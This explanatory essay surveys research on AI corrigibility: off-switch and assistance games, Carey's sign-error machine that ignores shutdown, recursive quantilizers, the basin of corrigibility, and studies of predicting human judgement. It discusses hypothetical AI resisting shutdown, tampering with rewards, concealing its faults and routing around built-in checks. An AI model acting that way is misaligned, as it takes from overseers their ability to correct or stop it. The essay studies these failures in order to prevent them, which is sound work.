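The result holds only if the robot treats the person's decision as evidence about U. If the robot thought people pressed the switch at random, waiting would leave it to chance whether the robot acted or was switched off. It could do at least as well by choosing the better option itself.

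### How sure a machine must be before it stops asking

Real people make mistakes, which changes the result. Suppose the assistant finds a box of what look like invoices and could send it for recycling. If the box holds only invoices, recycling it is worth 10 to the woman, who no longer has to store it. If the box also holds something she would want, recycling it is worth −20. The assistant believes there is a probability p that the box holds only invoices. If it asks her, she looks inside and judges correctly 90 per cent of the time.

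Recycling the box without asking is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), which is 30p − 20. If the assistant asks, she allows a good action nine times in ten and a bad one one time in ten. Asking is therefore worth 9p − 2(1 − p), which is 11p − 2. Leaving the box alone, the equivalent of switching off, is worth 0.

| Probability p that the box holds only invoices | Recycle without asking | Ask | Leave the box alone |
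|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −17 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 5.7 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 7.9 | 0 |
| 0.96 | 8.8 | 8.56 | 0 |

Asking is best when p is between about 0.18 and 0.947. Below that range, the assistant leaves the box alone without asking. Above it, the assistant recycles the box without asking, because it expects her mistaken refusals to lose more value than her correct ones would save. If she were right 99 per cent of the time, it would keep asking until p reached about 0.995.

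Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off when they modelled a person who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. Their example was a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

### Fully updated deference

If the assistant learns well, p will often rise above 0.947, and the assistant will stop asking. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. The machine defers to people because their decisions give it information. Once it has learned all it expects to learn from them, it has no reason to defer.

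This can happen even while the machine is very uncertain. An agent that can't learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average, a well-known result that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. Suppose p is 0.7 but the woman is tired and answers at random. Asking is then worth 0.5 and recycling is worth 1, so the assistant recycles the box, although it still thinks there is a 30 per cent chance this is a mistake.

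A defender of assistance games can reply that the machine should stop asking at this point. If p really is 0.96, consulting the woman makes the result slightly worse for her, and few people want to be asked about every envelope. This reply works if the machine's probabilities are right. But people want an off switch mainly in case those probabilities are wrong, and a machine that is confidently mistaken will also stop asking.

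Improving the human judge has limited benefit. If the woman never made mistakes, asking her would always be at least as good as acting, but at p = 0.99 it would be better by only 0.2. If the loss from interrupting her exceeded 0.2, the assistant would act without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also showed that a robot certain of what a person wants will defer only if that person is perfectly rational. *Human Control* (2023) sets similarly demanding conditions. In its model, an assistance-game agent obeys shutdown requests as it should if it has worked out the private knowledge on which the person acts, knows what the person has observed, and controls whether it shuts down, and if the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. The proof does not show that these conditions are necessary, but few people would meet the last one.

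Even an assistant that is certain of a person's values has a reason to keep asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the person may know something about the world that the robot does not. The assistant could know exactly which kinds of letters the woman treasures and still not know, as she does, that her aunt rang last night to ask for the invoices.

### When the machine has the wrong model

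*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if programmers make an error in the reward function. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games.) A corrigible system lets people correct it. Carey uses a definition by Soares and colleagues, which requires the system to shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, to have no incentive to press the button itself or prevent others from pressing it, and to build other systems only if they also obey shutdown commands.

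In Carey's game, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the two are equally likely. The machine should take the risky action when θ is 0 and the safe one when θ is 1. But in 10 per cent of cases a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the machine calculates the risky action's worth as 2 + 52θ.

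The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person tells it about θ. A sign error and θ = 1 occur together in 5 per cent of games, and each time the result is a loss of 50, or 2.5 per game on average. No game is worth more than 2, so the average result is negative whatever the person does. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the machine treats a shutdown order as information about θ, and no value of θ makes shutting down look better than carrying on.

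The same error would mislead the woman's assistant. If it counted the loss of something precious as +20, recycling the box would seem worth 13 at p = 0.7, and asking her could only lower that value.

Carey then tried several repairs. If programmers hard-code the machine to obey the button, the person can order the safe action first and then order a shutdown if the machine disobeys. This earns 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty machine will avoid the situation in which the button works if it can. Programmers could offer a large reward for shutting down, but then the working machines would shut down too and do nothing useful. They could also set the reward for shutting down equal to whatever the machine expected to gain by carrying on. Whether the machine avoids the button would then depend on minor details, such as whether it could reuse the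 button's parts.

These results are consistent with the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot's probabilities are correct. Carey objects that people need a shutdown button precisely when their other precautions have failed. He recommended looking for systems that obey shutdown commands as long as one small, carefully verified component works, even if the reward function or starting probabilities contain errors. He built his games to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they would. But the games do show that uncertainty about θ doesn't protect against a mistake in the formula that contains θ.

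*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises earlier results about machines resisting shutdown to any agent that simply maximises the reward it expects on its current beliefs. In the paper's setting, such an agent has no reason to choose shutdown, because shutting down earns nothing from then on, while states that people consider catastrophic earn a positive reward. The agent can also earn more by tampering with its rewards than in any other way.

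### Tests of assistance games

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on very small problems, with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in a version of the computer game Minecraft, where an assistant that can't see the plan helps a player build a house. The grid has 1,100 positions, each of which can hold one of ten block types, including air. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Placing or breaking a block earns a point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses a point if it moves the building further from it.

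A standard learning algorithm failed to produce a useful assistant. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little, but the researchers warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

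Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. One part estimates which block belongs in each position, and another predicts the player's next action. The assistant uses both to simulate how the game might continue before it acts. To train it, the researchers needed a simulated player that behaved like a person, which they made by combining planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions by five people.

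The simulated player took 245 building actions per house when working alone and 179 with the AssistanceZero assistant, which built about 26 per cent of the house. Another assistant was trained to imitate a human helper, roughly as developers train chatbots in the first stage after pretraining. It built about 3 per cent and saved the player almost no work.

Real players then built the same house alone, with each of these assistants, and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

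This is good evidence that a machine can be useful while remaining uncertain about a complicated goal. It is weaker evidence about the circularity objection, because every player had a definite house to build and there was an agreed way to score each block. Nobody in the study formed a preference while building, unlike the woman who formed hers while reading her father's letters. The experiment also did not test whether the assistant would let anyone switch it off.

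A later result shows a problem that can arise even without a programming error. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) considers a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks, with one block already on top of another. The shape the person wants requires the next block to go at the side. The other shape needs a block at the side and one on top, in either order. So the person is only twice as likely to put a block at the side if they want the first shape as if they want the second.

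If the robot starts with a belief b that the person wants the first shape, this move can raise that belief to at most 2b/(1 + b). A robot that starts at 0.25 only gets to 0.4, so it still considers the other shape more likely and completes it. If b is below one third, the person cannot prevent the robot from building the wrong shape, even though the robot knows both possible goals and the person acts perfectly rationally.

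In Lazarski and Fisac's solution, the robot assumes that the person chooses moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top, since that would have made their goal clear. So if the person puts the block at the side, the robot can conclude that they want the first shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that for one class of games, this reasoning lets the robot identify the goal in a single step.

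Earlier researchers had worried that such a robot might perform badly with people who were not trying to communicate. Lazarski and Fisac answer that the robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the outcome. But the person's goal still has to be among those the robot considers, so the method does not solve Carey's problem.

### When every correction can be corrected

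Carey's faulty machine can learn θ, but the formula that θ goes into is fixed. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, wanted a system with no such fixed part, and set out the idea in *Learning Normativity*, a 2020 research agenda. By normativity he meant correct behaviour, in the ordinary sense of what someone should or shouldn't do.

His main example is how children learn a language. The speech they hear contains mistakes, but they learn to tell these from correct usage. Adults teach them rules that have exceptions. Fluent speakers can usually tell whether a sentence is correct, but not always. Correct English doesn't quite match what people say, what the rules allow or what any speaker approves, yet nearly everyone learns it.

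Demski concluded from this that a learning system should treat no feedback as perfect. People make mistakes, and a person's ratings may be less reliable just before lunch. Their words are also ambiguous. Someone who calls something "weird" may mean that it is unusual or that it is bad. The system should be able to revise its interpretation of feedback later without discarding what was useful in it.

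He also held that no loss function, the score that training tries to minimize, is perfect. If designers can't write down people's values, they can let the machine learn them, but then they have to specify how it should learn. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that this requires assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake. Designers could let the machine learn those assumptions too, but they would then have to specify how. Each step makes some progress but leaves a new specification problem, with no obvious end.

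Demski proposed learning at all these levels together. For example, the woman might correct a decision by telling her assistant that it was wrong to discard the letters about beans. She might correct her earlier feedback by saying that her instruction to discard anything to do with business was bad. She might also tell the assistant how to learn from her feedback by saying that her instructions are generally unreliable until she has read a few of the letters.

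People could never give separate feedback at infinitely many levels, so the system has to apply what it learns at one level to others. A preference for simple explanations, for example, is useful at every level. If people teach the system at one level that it must not manipulate them, it should apply that lesson at the others too. Demski saw this as groundwork for giving a machine all the information Armstrong wanted it to have, not as a replacement for Armstrong's agenda.

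People should also be able to criticise the machine's methods even when its answers are right. The woman might object to an assistant that judges each letter by its first line, although it has made no mistakes so far. According to *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, the easiest way to allow this is to add a separate part that supervises the rest of the system, but then nothing would supervise that part. So people have to be able to criticise every part of the system, including the one that supervises the rest.

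A commenter on *Learning Normativity* suggested starting from the assumption that somebody is trying to communicate with the system, which is close to Lazarski and Fisac's later idea. The commenter compared this to the game Codenames. If your partner gives "blue" as a clue for two words, you can rule out "sky" and "water", because your partner would have said "weather" for those. The system could also treat its own source code as a message from its designers, who might have made an error in it. In principle, it could then discover a mistake like the one in Carey's game. Demski liked the idea but worried that the system could never get beyond whatever model of communication the designers built in. The commenter largely agreed, and said there was essentially no theory of how it could.

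### Recursive quantilizers

Demski also sketched a design, partly to show that his requirements were not impossible. It uses a quantilizer, which chooses less aggressively than an ordinary optimiser. An optimiser picks the action with the highest score, which may be disastrous if the score is slightly wrong. A quantilizer starts with a range of actions that are probably safe, such as things people might ordinarily do, and chooses at random among the top few per cent by score.

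If an action from the safe range has probability c of being catastrophic, a quantilizer that chooses from the top fraction q of that range has at most a c/q risk of catastrophe. With c at one in 100,000 and q at 1 per cent, the risk is at most one in 1,000.

A quantilizer needs a score and a safe range, and Demski's design uses quantilizers to choose both. *Recursive Quantilizers II*, his revised version, does this with systems that answer questions, including how to score other systems and which ones are probably safe. People provide the first score and safe range, and a quantilizer uses them to select a group of systems. The process then draws two systems from this group, takes a score from one and a safe range from the other, and uses them to select the next group. It repeats this step until another round would make no difference.

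The revision is meant to satisfy two requirements that seem to conflict: people must always be able to correct the system, and the system must be free to decide that they did not mean what they said. Demski proposes taking feedback literally in the first round and letting later rounds interpret it. If the woman marks the bean letters as wrongly discarded, the first round rejects every system that discards them. Later rounds can infer that she cares about friendship and has no particular interest in beans.

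### Where the design falls short

Demski published his doubts along with the designs. In the first version, each piece of feedback had a fixed effect that the system could never reinterpret. Most of the systems in the first round might also be harmful. These could choose innocent-looking successors with subtle faults and then disappear, so people correcting the final group would no longer find the systems that had caused the faults.

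The revised version deals with both problems in theory, but only if people give all their feedback before the process starts. In practice, they would watch the process, notice mistakes and add feedback as it ran. By then, a partly developed system might no longer respond to feedback on important matters because it assigned a very high probability to people being wrong.

Repeated selection also weakens the protection that quantilizers offer. In the example above, a second round could raise the limit on the risk from one in 1,000 to one in 10, and a third would leave no limit at all. Demski hoped that each round would be much better than the last at recognising catastrophes, which might keep the total risk small, but he could not show that it would. A single badly chosen score could affect every later round. He came to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point.

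He later suggested allowing only small changes to a system that was already good, and requiring each change to reduce the risk of catastrophe. But the earlier systems would have to estimate that risk, so the first one would need to be good at doing so.

Reviewers criticized the agenda as well as the design. In a 2021 review on behalf of a group of three, Jérémy argued that learning what people mean by their feedback restates the specification problem without solving it. Even if a lesson applies at every level, something still has to judge whether the system is applying it properly. A system that examines itself might end this series of judgments, but the result would depend heavily on its starting assumptions, and different systems might reach different conclusions. He also doubted that language has a single correct usage, since journalists and novelists follow different standards. Still,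 he thought the agenda described its open problems well and did not expect it to have solved them.

*Value learning in the absence of ground truth*, a 2024 comparison of three approaches, rates recursive quantilizers the most promising for anyone who doubts that there is one fixed set of human values to learn. According to the paper, they give a clear account of what counts as improvement but are hard to put into practice, and designers must already have some standard of good behaviour when they choose the first systems. At the time, its author planned only a small experiment.

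Another commenter suggested that a system that handles five levels might be enough if people cannot give useful feedback beyond the fifth. Demski answered that if people regard those with better working memory as better reasoners, the system should reason as if it had received the feedback people would have given with better working memory. This is reasonable, but it brings back the idealised judge, and nobody can check the system's guess against a real answer.

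### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have long defended a similar way of reasoning without a final authority. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman argued that we justify rules of inference by checking that they fit the inferences we accept, and justify particular inferences by checking that they follow the rules. When the two conflict, we give up whichever we are less willing to keep. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the circle was virtuous.

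John Rawls applied the method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its end point reflective equilibrium. Someone might believe that promises are binding and also that it is right to break a lunch appointment to help an injured stranger. They could add an exception to the principle or decide that they should keep the appointment. They keep revising until their principles and judgements fit together, and start again if a new case creates a conflict.

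Demski's process is much like a person's search for equilibrium among their own beliefs, except that his system also adjusts its beliefs to feedback from people. The process stops when another round would change nothing.

The standard objection is that beliefs can fit together and still be wrong. In 1980 the philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett gave the example of the gambler's fallacy. Some people think red becomes more likely after a long run of black at roulette. They might accept both this general rule and the bets that follow from it. Their beliefs would then be in equilibrium, but they would still lose money.

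Ethics has no test like the roulette wheel, which can expose a mistake about chance. A slaveholder might make his principles and judgements agree perfectly by deciding that some people do not matter. Rawls's followers would ask him to consider rival moral theories and everything known about the people he enslaves. This would make his position much harder to maintain, but the method does not guarantee that he will give it up.

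A commenter on *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* was more hopeful, arguing that a small mistake at the start might do no harm. A theory that applies to itself has to change if it implies, for instance, that one of its own beliefs probably came from deception. There are presumably far fewer self-consistent theories than inconsistent ones, so many slightly different starting points might lead to the same consistent theory.

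That may be true of small mistakes. But Demski expected many value systems to be as consistent as ours and reachable from as many starting points, and he expected most of them to be catastrophic. If he is right, the consistency of a system's beliefs doesn't show which of these value systems it has reached. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as from people who object to what the system does.

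### Whether a roughly corrigible system corrects itself

Paul Christiano is more optimistic about small mistakes, and has argued that a system need not be perfectly corrigible at first. A roughly corrigible system tries to help people find and fix its faults, including faults in its corrigibility, so each correction should make the next one easier. He describes such systems as being in a basin of attraction, meaning that they should move toward full corrigibility even if they start with different flaws.

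If this is right, designers need only a system that starts inside the basin. They don't have to specify values, or even corrigibility, perfectly. Demski agreed that corrigibility has to apply to itself in this way. In the discussion of *Recursive Quantilizers II*, he quoted a description of Christiano's work in which a corrigible agent is cautious about whether it is aligned and equally cautious about whether it is corrigible.

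However, nobody knows where the edge of the basin is, and it is hard to tell beforehand how much human input is enough to put a system inside it. Demski thought that a system with too little input would produce nonsense, one with somewhat more might become very capable but harmful, and only one with enough would reliably improve. The commenter who had questioned the number of levels added that the earliest feedback matters most, because it shapes how the system understands everything people tell it afterwards, and a mistake at that stage could teach it to ignore them.

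Carey's sign error is a natural counterexample, since a tiny change to the program makes the machine completely unresponsive. Christiano could answer that this machine was never roughly corrigible, because it responded to people only to earn its reward. That seems fair, but it means a reward function that is almost right does not put a system in the basin. Designers have to make accepting correction one of the system's own goals, and they have no agreed way to do this or to check whether they have succeeded.

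Demski doubted that anyone could define corrigibility well at a fixed number of levels, since it involves distrusting any fixed definition of what is valuable. The commenter preferred a more modest plan. A fixed way of interpreting feedback might work even for systems far more capable than people, and developers could watch for when it stopped working and use those systems to help design the next ones. This plan would fail if the systems concealed their faults until it was too late to fix them. Demski replied that even a system slightly cleverer than any human, with slightly wrong values, could gain great influence and steer alignment research in the wrong direction.

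### When people could leave

In an assistance game, the machine stops asking people what they want when it decides that asking is no longer worthwhile. The woman's assistant stops asking about invoices when p passes 0.947, and it calculates p itself. If it reaches 0.96, it may have learned what she wants or its model may be wrong, and it can't tell which. To find out, someone would have to check some boxes that the assistant was sure about, and the assistant has no reason of its own to offer them.

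Designers could build in such checks, for example by requiring the assistant to show her one box in twenty, however sure it is. The assistant would calculate that this wastes a little of her time, but it would give her a chance to discover that the calculation was wrong, provided the assistant did not find a way around the rule.

People can stop helping to train such a system much sooner than they can stop guiding it in use. After recording their 18 sessions, Laidlaw and colleagues trained their assistant with a simulated player. They suggest training chatbots in the same way, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the assistant has completed the task. The person using the chatbot would still answer its questions and correct its mistakes.

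Demski's version has no set point at which people must leave or stay. Once another round changes nothing, the system can carry on without them until they have something new to tell it. But a system that has stopped changing may just be consistently wrong, and people who had left would not be there to object. He accepted that the system could not learn to reason well unless people examined real examples of its reasoning at some stage, and he intended the process to be interactive.

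The commenter's modest plan would let people leave the loop gradually. Developers would give the system a list of situations in which it could act freely, and it would fall back on some safe, limited behaviour in all others. They would extend the list as they gained confidence. After correcting her assistant's work on three of the nine boxes, the woman might let it recycle printed catalogues without asking, but still want to see anything written by hand.

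## Can predictions of human judgement be trusted without asking people?

Before the woman lets her assistant recycle printed catalogues without asking, she needs some reason to think it can predict what she would say about them. Bridgers asked Steiner how anyone would know that such predictions were accurate. Several groups of researchers have now measured this, though nearly all of their measurements depended on asking people. AI systems do well on familiar questions, sometimes better than a single paid rater, but worse on personal quirks and on choices that involve real money.

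### Simulations of named people

A digital twin is a language model that uses material about a particular person to answer questions as that person would. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues built digital twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer asked each person about their life and opinions for about two hours. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. They repeated the survey, test and games two weeks later, because people do not always give the same answers twice.

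The first version of the study reported that the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. A revised version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adds comparisons that help readers interpret such figures. The last column of the table divides each result by the participants' own consistency.

| Source of the prediction | Matches the person's answer | Relative to the person's own consistency |
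|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model given demographic details only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A relative accuracy of 85 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, since someone who knew nothing about a participant could reach 75 per cent by always giving the most common answer. Age, sex, race and similar details added almost nothing to that. The interview and survey answers together closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and the participants' own consistency.

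This consistency is a useful benchmark, but it isn't an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose a woman who mostly favours a policy says yes nine times in ten, more or less at random. Two of her answers will match 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a machine that always predicts yes will be right 90 per cent of the time. A simulation could predict her answers better than she repeats them, and one that only equals her consistency may still be missing something about her. The retest also doesn't show whether a different answer is a slip or a change of mind. If people form some of their preferences as they go, part of the missing 20 per cent reflects preferences that a record of their past answers would leave out.

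Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview. Participants still stated the answer to about one question in ten during the interview, usually while discussing something else, and gave the model grounds to infer the answers to about four in ten more. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. This is a sensible way to predict people, and it works best when they have already revealed something close to the answer.

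The results differed in the economic games, where simulations given both interviews and surveys missed people's choices by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simulations given only demographic details missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The simulated people came closer than the real ones to choosing whatever earned the most money, even with two hours of conversation to draw on. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people understand themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. This should discourage a designer who thinks people reveal their wants only when they have to give something up.

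### Digital twins and new questions

Other researchers could not fully check the 2024 results because the interviews were not public. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore built a public dataset, *Twin-2K-500*. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personalities, reasoning and economic preferences, then repeated 88 of the questions after at least two weeks. Participants matched their earlier answers with an average accuracy of 81.7 per cent. Digital twins built from the data predicted participants' answers to held-back questions with about 72 per cent accuracy, which is 88 per cent of the participants' own score.

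Most of those held-back questions came from famous experiments in behavioural economics, which may have been in the language model's training data. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and sharing misinformation, and gave each twin the questions its human counterpart answered. The studies had 1,784 human participants in total.

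The accuracy score in this test measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. Random answers score 0.629 on average. The twins, which were given hundreds of answers from each participant, scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 with only demographic details and 0.734 with no information about the person, so the hundreds of answers added almost no accuracy.

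The twins did somewhat better at ranking people, for example at predicting that one participant would like a product more than another would. The average correlation with the real answers was 0.20, compared with 0.145 with demographic details and 0.08 with no personal information. A correlation of 0.20 is still weak, about as strong as the link between height and intelligence.

Twins may be more useful for predicting groups. For a typical outcome, the average of all the twins estimated the human average about as accurately as a survey of ten people would. That could help a company decide whether a question is worth asking, though it would not tell the woman's assistant what she in particular wants. Peng and colleagues also asked experts to predict how the twins would behave, but they generally failed. Anyone who hopes to use predictions only where they are reliable therefore needs to do some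 testing to find out where that is.

The two projects used different models, questions and scores, so the difference between their results doesn't show how much accuracy falls on new questions. Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng's tests in their revision and found that simulations given demographic details agreed with a generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and with the actual person only 61 per cent. Simulations given interviews and surveys agreed with the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and with the person 73 per cent. Better models with better material may well outperform the twins of 2025. But the questions in Park's comparison came from a well-known survey of attitudes, and a machine that replaces human judges will have to predict their answers to questions nobody has asked them.

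### AI ratings in place of human ones

Developers use predicted judgement to train chatbots. They usually have people compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. With AI feedback, another model makes the comparisons. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used AI feedback based on a short list of written principles to train a chatbot to be harmless, but still used human comparisons to train it to be helpful. A year later, Lee and colleagues at Google compared human and AI feedback for training models to summarise text. People preferred the summaries from each method to a baseline model's about 70 per cent of the time, and when they compared the two methods directly, they preferred each about equally often.

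This was an early sign that AI ratings could work as well as human ones, at least for summaries. But the judges who found them equal were people, and the rating model had already learned a lot from people.

In part of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to judge which of two chatbot answers was more helpful and harmless. It reached 65.5 per cent accuracy after training on human labels and 65.2 per cent after training on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial model. Wen and colleagues suggest that the similarity may not be a coincidence, since GPT-4o's ability to judge helpfulness may depend on the human ratings its developers used. If they are right, AI feedback partly reuses old human judgements. This is a cheap way for developers to apply those judgements again, but it doesn't check them independently.

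AI judges also agree more with people when they have a standard to apply. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that removing either the written criteria or an example of a good answer made their scores correlate less with human judgements, and that removing the criteria had the larger effect.

### Training without labels

The larger study by Wen and colleagues trained models without any labels from people or other models. Their method, internal coherence maximization, is based on the idea that a model that has read enough human writing already has concepts such as truth and helpfulness. The method searches for a set of labels that fits one of these concepts.

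For example, a model might have to label these four claims true or false:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on a software test.

The method scores a complete set of labels as

U = α · P − I

where P measures how confidently the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. It would be a contradiction to call both of the first two claims true. The search begins with about eight random labels, adds or changes one at a time, repairs contradictions, and usually keeps changes that raise the score. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, so that it doesn't get stuck early on.

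Both the sensible labelling (false, true, false, true) and its exact opposite are free of contradictions, so logic alone can't determine which to choose. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty with reversing the signs of a planner and a reward function. The sensible labels are easier for the model to predict because of how people use the word "harmless", and this settles the choice.

A model trained on its own labels scored 77.0 per cent at checking answers to school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1 per cent when trained on correct labels. On common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9 and 92.0 per cent. On judging helpfulness and harmlessness, it scored 68.0 per cent, compared with 65.5 per cent when trained on human labels.

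The test behind that last result also used human labels. Each training label came from one annotator, while the correct answers in the test came from a majority vote among four. The model therefore came closer to what several people agreed on than it did after learning from single annotators. This advantage is real and common, since a single rater may be tired or careless, but it does not show that the model was better than people at judging what is helpful.

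Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as a chatbot trained on Anthropic's human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for mathematics and code. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so the chatbots were judged by the company's existing standard rather than by asking people which they preferred.

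The method did no better than guessing on a task designed to defeat it. The researchers imagined somebody who loves poems about the sun, and in every pair they marked the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one. They told the model only to pick the better poem. The woman's fondness for letters about beans is the same kind of preference. No existing writing would reveal it, though she could state it in one sentence once she knew it herself.

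A model can also settle on the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several such methods on texts with two features, one of which stood out more to the model. On a collection of online comments, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the comments' toxicity at least about as well as their sexual explicitness, even when the instructions were to judge explicitness. Methods that learn from easy labelled examples had the same problem, so a few human labels are not guaranteed to fix it.

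Training without labels still uses a lot of human input. People wrote the text from which the model learned its concepts, described each task, chose the consistency rules and supplied the test answers. Wen and colleagues expect that developers will still need people to write the principles a chatbot should follow and to check that the model interprets them as intended. Their result is good evidence that people need not label thousands of examples of a concept the model has already learned, but it gives little reason to expect the method to work for a preference that nobody has expressed.

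### Sending people only the doubtful cases

If a system can flag its doubtful predictions, people could judge those and leave the rest to the machine. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried this on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They had careful human raters label 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers as accurate or inaccurate, then compared an AI fact-checker with 475 ordinary online raters.

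The AI searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence by the share of runs that agreed with it. When this share was 0.62 or lower, they used a majority vote of the human raters instead. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Rater | All 1,918 sentences | 280 doubtful sentences | Remaining 1,638 |
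|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% | about 92% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% | about 82% |
| AI, with people on the doubtful sentences | 89.3% | 71.3% | about 92% |

An individual person was right 75.1 per cent of the time, so the AI was much better than the typical rater. People judged only one sentence in seven but still improved the result, because they did better than the AI where it was unsure. The gain is modest, and it may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences on which they report the results.

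Only one form of help from the AI raised the figure further. Combined accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent when raters saw the web pages and quotations the AI had found, without its verdict, and the researchers again took a majority vote. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters more likely to go wrong when the AI was wrong. In a later round, after more practice, raters individually reached 82.7 per cent without help. By then the evidence made no measurable difference, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

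The arrangement does not catch the AI's confident mistakes. Going by the figures, the AI would be wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no human judge would see. Sending all of those sentences to the raters would not have helped, because the raters would have introduced more errors than they removed. Finding the confident mistakes would require better judges, such as the careful raters who supplied the original labels, and it would be practical to use them on only a sample.

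Jain and colleagues claim that people are the source of human values, but their experiment didn't test this because it concerned facts. A statement about a mountain's height can be false even if every rater accepts it. The experiment does show that choosing only people or only machines is too crude, and that the best way to divide the work between them can change within months as the raters improve.

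### Standards that change during grading

People's judgements can change as they read examples, but these comparisons treat each judgement as a fixed answer for the machine to match. The woman gave her assistant a rule about business letters and dropped it after reading a few letters. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports that professionals did the same.

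EvalGen is a tool that helps software developers check a language model's output automatically. It suggests criteria and writes several possible tests for each one, which are either small programs or instructions for an AI judge. It then asks the developer to mark some outputs good or bad, and keeps the tests that agree best with those marks. Nine developers tried it on a model that had to list the people, companies and other named things in 100 tweets.

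The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they found out what their criteria were by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not thought of. Five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any list that included something other than a proper noun, but after reading more lists they decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. Another, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," noticed that the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and had to work out whether copying names from hashtags was acceptable at all.

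One of the nine participants twice marked an output as bad despite believing it was fine, to stay consistent with earlier marks. A machine that predicted those marks perfectly would have been wrong about what the participant believed. When asked whether the finished tests agreed with their marks, the nine participants gave answers ranging from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale.

The study is small, with one main task, sessions of about an hour, and no comparison group. Other researchers have since seen people revise their criteria in similar ways. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), a study of the tool EvalAssist, some users made their criteria more precise over time and others made them more general. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that both domain experts and ordinary users changed and added criteria after reading outputs. It also raises the possibility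 that they were partly reacting to those particular outputs.

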